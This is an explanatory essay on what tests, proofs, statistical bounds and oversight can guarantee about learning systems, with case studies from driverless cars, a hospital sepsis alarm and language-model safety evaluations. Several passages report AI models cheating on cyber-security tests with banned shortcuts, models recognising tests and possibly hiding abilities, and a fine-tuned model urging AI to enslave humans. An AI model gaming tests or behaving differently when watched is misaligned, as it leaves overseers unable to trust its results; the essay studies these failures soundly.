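# Partial Remedies for the Risks of Learning AI Systems, and What Each Can Guarantee

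## Learning systems, their risks and what a guarantee would be

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data or feedback instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, spam filters, programs that read X-rays and the driving software of autonomous cars all work this way. The method succeeds at tasks for which nobody knows how to write the rules, such as recognising a cat in a photograph. But because no person wrote the rules, no one can predict everything the system will do. Engineers, companies and governments have tried many remedies. They test systems before release, prove theorems about them, choose learning methods with statistical bounds, attach automatic monitors, put people in charge of decisions, control later changes, bring in outside auditors, set up review committees and pass laws. All of these remedies are partial, and knowing how a system learns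 helps explain the limits of each.

### How a system gets its behaviour from data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a program to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. They made 4,000 pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. The program was a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula. It multiplies the pixel values by numbers called weights and adds up the results, repeats this over several layers, and ends with two scores, one for "star" and one for "moon". Each of the 40,000 pixels connects to each of the 1,024 units in the first layer, so even this toy network has more than 40 million weights.

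Before training, the weights are random, so the network's answers are useless. The computer runs 100 pictures through the network and calculates the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the wrong label a higher score than the right one. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process with the next 100 pictures. Geirhos and colleagues went through the whole set five times, shifting the weights 200 times in total. By then the network labelled every training picture correctly.

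In the training pictures, though, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter and the moons in the other two. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network had learned to use position. It still did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers scattered the shapes over the whole canvas, its accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. Nothing in the training data could have ruled out the position rule, because it makes no mistakes on those data. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like this a shortcut.

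They also trained a second network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so its output depends little on position. It scored 100% on both sets. The builder's choices therefore matter as well as the data, but here the researchers already knew which shortcut to design against. People can rarely write down the full intended rule for photographs or medical records, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts.

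A frozen system keeps the weights it had when training ended, while a continuing learner goes on changing from data or feedback as people use it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew a similar distinction in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared game-playing machines that rate every move by a fixed formula with machines that stop from time to time to review past games and work out new weights. The advantage of continued learning is that a trick an opponent discovers may stop working, whereas the opponent can use it indefinitely against a fixed machine. But a test describes only the weights as they were on the day of the test, so updates after release are a separate problem.

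### Four sources of risk

Training raises or lowers a score, and that score may measure the wrong thing. The checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s is a clear example. It rated each position by a weighted sum of board features and adjusted most of the weights from experience, but Samuel fixed the term for the advantage in pieces by hand. He noted in 1959 that if someone reverses the sign of that term, the program plays to give its pieces away, and learning makes it better at doing so. The learning procedure cannot detect the error because it takes the score as given. Wiener worried about the same fault in military machines. One trained on war games with badly chosen rules for victory could satisfy those rules and still lose the country.

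Current models also achieve scores using forbidden methods. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave five leading models cyber-security tests, and all five used banned shortcuts to reach the goal. When the testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models less than half the time said that using them was wrong.

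Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use. The scattered stars are one example, and a more serious one comes from medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise marks that identified the hospital, such as a metal token visible on the scan. Since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, recognising the hospital was enough for a fairly good guess. Developers commonly measure accuracy on data they held back from training. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) object that conditions in use often differ from those in training. Their example is a self-driving car that learned on Swedish roads and then meets kangaroos in Australia.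 Some of the most capable models can also tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, so they can behave differently when tested.

Some behaviour is harder to explain by unfamiliar inputs. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. They expected the resulting model to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also began to give violent or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions unrelated to programming, and to assert that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

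As one might expect, training on secure code did not have this effect in the control experiments. More surprisingly, neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the example had asked for it, say for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content, but they say much about the effect remains unexplained. A tester who examined only the code the model wrote would have had no reason to look for the effect.

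The last source of risk is feedback, where a system's outputs change the world that it or its successor learns from. Developers train language models on text from the web, which now contains a great deal of machine-written text. Tan and colleagues already thought such text unavoidable in any uncleaned collection. One model's mistakes can therefore become training examples for the next.

The speed of a feedback loop is easier to see in a case without any learning. In *Intellectual Debt*, the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) retells the story of two booksellers who offered the same used book about flies on Amazon in 2011. One seller always set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and every day the other reset its own to 127.059% of the first's. Each rule makes commercial sense by itself, but together they raise the price by about 27% a day. A biologist found the book listed at $1.7 million,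 a price that a $100 book rising at that rate would pass in about six weeks.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener's article, published in *Science* in May 1960, disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He cited an IBM checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it, with tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine sooner or later, but he argued that if understanding takes longer than the machine takes to act, criticism comes too late to prevent anything. Anyone who starts a machine that they cannot stop in time had therefore better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

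Samuel answered in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). The newsletter Pessimists Archive prints the sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" included. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported for *Fortune* that Samuel still held that a machine would do nothing until somebody had shown it how, and that people would necessarily remain in charge. In notes from 1981, Samuel (1981) called the fears "largely unjustified".

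The two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel's claim is about where behaviour comes from, and he has a good case. People chose the star pictures, the loss and the training procedure, and the 40 million weights follow from those choices and some random starting values. Wiener's claim is about whether anyone can foresee the result in time, and the later evidence favours him. Betley and colleagues knew exactly what was in their 6,000 training examples and were still surprised by the result. Samuel's position is still useful, because if people supply the data, the score and the procedure, a remedy can change any of them.

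### Three kinds of assurance

A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a statement about future behaviour that must hold if its listed assumptions hold. It needs a specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do. "Label every star as a star" is close to a specification. Much of the difficulty with today's chatbots comes from requirements like "Give no harmful advice", which are not nearly exact enough.

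Logical assurance is proof that a statement holds in every case it covers. For example, a star of fixed size and angle fits in fewer than 40,000 places on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels, so a computer can run the network on all of them. If every answer is right, the network is proven to recognise that star anywhere on the canvas. The check does not establish anything about a star one pixel wider. Realistic inputs are too numerous to run one at a time, so a proof has to cover whole regions of them at once.

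Statistical assurance holds with a stated confidence under a stated way of sampling. Suppose a network gets 300 pictures right out of 300 drawn at random from those it will be used on. We can then say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, because a network with a higher rate would get all 300 right less than one time in twenty. This assurance covers only the kind of pictures sampled. The first star-and-moon network could probably have passed the same test on pictures with the original arrangement, but that result would not have limited its error rate on the scattered ones.

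Procedural assurance means that somebody carried out a given step, such as a second engineer looking through the training pictures, an auditor inspecting the records or a committee signing the form. On its own, this implies nothing definite about what the system will do next, so it is not a guarantee in the strict sense. Its value depends on evidence that the step tends to catch problems. A reviewer might or might not have noticed that all the stars were in two corners. The advantage of procedure is that people can review, record and assign responsibility even where nobody can write a specification.

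### Misses, false alarms and the value of a partial remedy

Many remedies are essentially checks that sort cases into harmful and harmless. Such a check can miss a harmful case or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests to a system are harmful, and that a check catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It then raises about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. A stricter setting might catch the tenth harmful request but would also raise many more false alarms, and the staff who must read them all may start to skim.

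Misses are also much harder to count than false alarms, because reviewers see only the cases that a search flags. The AI Security Institute faced this problem when it used a language model to search test records for cheating by other models. Its staff revised the search tool several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They still present their figures as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported from a similar search. This check removes false alarms from the total but cannot recover misses, and the agency warns that there may be some.

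A check that misses some failures can still be worth using, and medicine has long been in a comparable situation. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown, and aspirin went on sale almost a century before anyone could explain it. Zittrain calls this intellectual debt: people use an answer now and put off the explanation, perhaps forever. Machine learning creates this debt in many fields. Zittrain would still let people use unexplained answers, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he wants a record of where society relies on such answers, with more concern for health predictions than for pizza recipes.

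Partial remedies can also be useful and still create risk. The check in the example reduces ten harmful requests to one, which is a real gain but not a guarantee. A proof about one size of star is useful in a factory that prints only that size, provided its operators know what the proof covers. The danger is that people may trust a remedy too much. Zittrain compares them to a chicken that takes the farmer's daily visits with feed as a promise of more. If a company trusts its check enough to open the system to ten times as many requests, and the share of harmful ones stays the same, ten harmful requests will get through again.

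## What a count of test failures can show

The most direct way to check a system whose behaviour nobody can predict is to run it many times and count the failures. Even if no run fails, the system may still fail at some rate, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that is plausible.

### The bound from a clean test run

Let R be a system's reliability, the chance that it handles one randomly drawn case correctly. If the cases are independent, the chance that it handles n of them correctly in a row is Rⁿ, so the chance that it fails at least once in n tests is C = 1 − Rⁿ. If n tests produce no failures, the tester can rule out a reliability of R or worse with confidence C.

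For 95% confidence, Rⁿ has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln R = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When the failure rate f = 1 − R is small, ln R is almost exactly −f, so f is about 3/n. After n tests with no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is how the 300 correctly labelled pictures in the previous section gave a bound of 1%.

Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts on a chatbot and gets no harmful answers. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. If users send a billion requests a day, that bound allows for 300,000 harmful answers a day. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but the developer can't tell from this test. To bring the bound down to three a day, the developer would need a billion prompts with no harmful answers. A test with one failure is still useful, though the bound for n prompts rises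 from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

As with the pictures, the bound covers only cases like those sampled, and test prompts are often unlike real requests. It also holds only if the system does not change after testing and the tester recognises every failure.

"Confidence" describes the test, which a system at the bound would pass only one time in twenty, and is not the probability that this particular system is good. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which updates the observer's prior belief using the test results. For an observer with no prior belief, a program that has run for t hours without failure has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failure. So after 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, and only a 10% chance of running for 9,000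 more.

### Failure rates too small to measure

For some uses, the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. In civil aviation, the target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

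In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test such a system. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. The average time to failure is then 10 hours divided by one billionth, or 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years for a single copy. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait for the first failure is 114 years. A serious test would take even longer because it would need several failures, since one gives a very imprecise estimate.

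Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate of about three failures per million billion inputs. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the last of the 23 faults would alone take about 340,000 years of testing.

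Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving testers with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new, possibly worse fault, and only another long run without failure can give testers confidence that it hasn't.

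Some of this arithmetic is more favorable for today's software. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant computer, whereas a chatbot's developer can run thousands of copies at once. Chatbot tests also don't have to wait for events in the outside world. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers could try each input in a tenth of a second. But they added that somebody must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. I expect the same for open-ended answers from a language model.

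### Why adding other evidence does not close the gap

Testing is seldom the only evidence. A company may also have a good record with similar products, a careful development process and proofs about parts of the design. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much such evidence adds. If a development method has produced n products that all met the required standard, and we start with no prior belief about the method, the chance that the next product will meet the standard is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, that chance is 6/7, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that the new product falls short. The formula is optimistic because it relies on the next product resembling the earlier ones and on somebody having confirmed that those met the standard.

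An observer can base a prior belief on this record and then add a long test without failures. This gives more confidence than either kind of evidence alone, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the improvement is modest. In one of their examples, the system must have an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. An observer who believes after the test that the system meets this requirement must essentially have believed it before the test. Other additions also have weaknesses. A proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones, and separately written backup programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

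A very reliable system may well exist without anyone being able to show that it is that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini describe two responses to this problem. Aviation regulators declined to set a numerical failure rate for software and asked instead for good engineering practice and documentation, which the two researchers consider far short of the assurance needed. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software had less than a one in 10,000 chance of failing each time the plant needed it, so the rest of the plant had to provide any further safety required. The second approach seems sounder to me because it relies on the software only as far as tests can justify.

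### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driving lies between these extremes, because crashes are common enough to count but deaths are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula C = 1 − Rⁿ to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American driving caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

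A real fleet will sooner or later have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far it must drive to measure its rate within 20%. The uncertainty of a count shrinks with the square root of the number of events, and a margin of 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing a real improvement takes still more driving, as Kalra and Paddock calculated for several outcomes:

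| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, to match the human rate | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the human rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one* | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*With an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement.

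Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Companies have since accumulated miles by carrying passengers. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, enough to use the injury column of the table. This does not refute Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, since most of the evidence arrived only after the cars were in service.

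### Injuries and deaths in the Waymo data

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the miles driven, that is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. A count of 182 is enough to estimate Waymo's rate to within about 15%, so chance cannot explain a gap this large.

The human figure is less certain. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but Waymo has a financial interest in the result.

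The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research body, used a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 separate incidents involving automated cars from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had on comparable roads. The rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower, with a 95% interval of 68% to 89%.

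The two sources agree partly by coincidence, because they use different baselines. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues have an unadjusted rate of 1.27 for the wider urban area. A harsh comparison would set Waymo's own overall injury rate, which includes every alleged injury, against the institute's unadjusted human rate of 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. It seems safe to say that these cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile on these streets than human drivers, though the exact percentage depends on the baseline.

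Part of the reduction has nothing to do with driving skill, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty and so had no one inside to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than that average and still drive worse than an attentive person. Some kinds of crash are still too rare to compare. Teoh and colleagues found only three collisions with cyclists. The resulting rate was 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high.

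Deaths are harder to assess because fatal crashes are rare. The institute's study found none among the Waymo cars, while human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, ordinary drivers would have about 1.1 involvements in 50 million miles and would have none about one time in three, so the zero is very weak evidence that Waymo cars are in fewer fatal crashes.

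The larger total of 271 million miles should be more informative, since human drivers at the same rate would have had about six fatal crashes. But Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths and serious injuries in one category, "serious injury or worse". The published reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, implies about three Waymo crashes in that category, excluding any for which the company could not obtain the police report. If none of the three was fatal, the 3/n bound gives at most 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, half the human figure of 2.2. If all three were fatal, the upper bound would be about 2.9, and we could not rule out that the cars have fatal crashes as often as human drivers do. The combined category is good evidence of fewer severe crashes, but it cannot show by itself that the death rate has fallen. Measuring that rate within 20% would still take billions of miles.

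### What pooling the miles assumes

Waymo changes its software, so the 271 million miles belong to a series of versions, but all these totals combine them as if they came from a single driver with a fixed failure rate. Suppose the current version has driven 20 million miles without a death. Its record alone then gives an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, many times the human rate. We can apply the whole record to the current version only if we assume that no update made the software appreciably worse. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about fixes applies here, because a fix can introduce a new fault that doesn't resemble the old one.

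The assumption has some support. Teoh and colleagues note that a 2017 study found 64% fewer crashes for Google's cars and a 2024 study found 55% fewer for Waymo's, close to the 68% they found themselves. These similar results suggest that the developer's process has so far kept updates bad enough to affect common crashes off the road, but the results would not reveal an update that doubled a very rare kind of failure.

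The pooled result also mostly reflects three cities, because about 90% of the miles come from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Atlanta contributes only 8.6 million miles, with no serious-injury crash. Waymo lists this as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance and would have none roughly one time in seven. The institute's results vary between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

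A pooled rate is an average across the places in the data, and it applies to a new place only if that place is similar in the ways that affect the rate. None of Waymo's cities in these data gets much snow, and both comparisons leave out freeways. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the deployments they studied and do not extend them to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data. The institute's president, David Harkey, likewise called the cars safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

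### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

A count of test failures gives every clean answer the same weight. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes into account how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, which a count leaves out. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 100 will usually pass a single trial, as will a prompt with a probability of one in a billion, but the first is much more worrying.

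Their method first estimates this probability p for each of, say, 1,000 test prompts. It converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keeps the ten highest. It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the probability to expect from the worst prompt in 10,000 or 100,000.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 should produce the behaviour one time in ten. A developer could predict this without having observed a single harmful answer.

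The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is straight. They tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, which understates the risk. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

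To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller test with freely written answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and an attacker who adapts to the model will violate that assumption. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of prompts but have not tested this.

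### Estimating very small probabilities directly

Measuring p by running repeated trials takes a very large number of them when p is tiny. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much a single trial misses. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

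They then reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which pushes it towards harmful answers. They sample from this version, use another model to judge each answer, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose a harmful answer appears one time in ten from the unsafe version and one time in 10,000 from the original. In 500 samples it turns up about 50 times, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The weighted average is 50/1,000 divided by 500, which is the correct one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have found nothing in 500 tries. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

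The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that its paraphrases are low-risk. Estimates for many prompts are more useful. Using 30% of the rephrased requests, the researchers could predict fairly accurately how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given level of risk.

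Importance sampling is correct on average only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harm, a limited sample will usually miss it, and the estimate will be too low. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. The judge can also make an estimate too high. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, ordinary sampling will give an estimate of about one in 1,000 even when the true failure rate is one in a million.

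*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that estimates the probability of an extreme behaviour using only prompts and answers. RareTrap turns random numbers into prompts and scores each answer for severity, for example by its length. It keeps the most severe fraction, makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and accepts a change only if the answer stays above the current severity threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage. If a tester keeps 10% three times and 30% of the last group passes the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

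With as few as 200 trials, the method found and measured runaway answers in ten open models and two commercial ones. But its prompts are strings of word fragments chosen using another model's vocabulary, and the probabilities change with the choice of that model, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. A developer can use the results to compare two models on the same artificial prompts, but not to predict how many runaway answers customers will receive.

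## Why test results may not hold in use

Even when a system passes many tests, the results cover only the cases the testers tried, under the conditions they set up. The system can behave differently in use for three reasons: it may receive different inputs, the testers may not have found everything it can do, or it may recognise the test and change its behaviour there. Adding more test cases of the same kind does not help with any of these.

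### A hospital alarm on new patients

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell in time who has it. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

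Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a hospital cannot use it alone to work out how many of its alerts will be false, which also depends on the threshold and on how rare sepsis is.

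University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They identified 2,552 sepsis cases (7% of stays) from the medical records. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was correct. Alerts would have been most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 such cases.

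The fall to 0.63 reflects a stricter test as well as new patients, because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also an input to the model. It could therefore score well by using signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, much as the pneumonia program described earlier relied on marks that identified the hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the disagreement to the differing definitions and said that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

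Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can refit to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had refitted it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. The new version is a clear improvement, and this time Epic's figures broadly matched the results elsewhere. But as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the old version.

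The new version also behaves differently from hospital to hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

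The hospital must also score the test to match how staff will use the alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model, without refitting, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Counting each stay once, by its highest relevant score, gave an AUROC of 0.86. Checking the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method gives a higher figure because patients without sepsis typically went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Many hospitals also mute alerts for a while after each one. With eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

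### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Testers also check language models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Success shows that a model can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a statement about a model's abilities "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits how the testers drew them out.

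Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, and under-elicitation means not doing enough of it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the main techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to split a task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, or generate many answers and keep the best. They can also build a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly and feeds it the results of its own actions. Such techniques can improve results as much as training the model with five to twenty times the computing power.

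A test can underestimate a model simply by stopping it too soon. Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and most tests cap the number a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied this cap. About 8% of the tasks in its cyber-security tests had no successful run until the cap reached 10 million tokens, and some took 50 million. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

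AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly two hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. The bounds in the previous section do not help here, because a thousand failed attempts at 2.5 million tokens limit the success rate only at that budget.

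AISI now runs models at several token budgets and plots the results. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is more reassuring. On a set of health questions, for example, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

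But the curve may be flat only for the scaffold the testers chose. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses one simple scaffold throughout and therefore calls its results a conservative lower bound.

Testers can also try to match the effort of a real attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which ties the resources for elicitation to those available to the attackers the developer worries about, and includes further training of the model on the dangerous task. The reviewers gave this 75% because the policy did not state what resources it assumed attackers would have. Any such assumption also becomes outdated as tokens get cheaper, since an attacker may be able to afford next year what the testers could not afford before release.

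### How well models recognise a test

All these techniques assume that the model is trying to do well. If it recognises a test, it might hide an ability, behave more carefully than usual, or behave worse because nothing real is at stake.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from public collections of real chats and coding sessions. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the conversation served a real need or was part of a benchmark. Each answer counts as 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use", and the average is the transcript's score. The researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions separately for each model, because questions that suit one model may work poorly on another.

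The AUROC is the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one. Across 12 models, it ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models had higher AUROCs in each of the three commercial families, rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's. The four open models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81.

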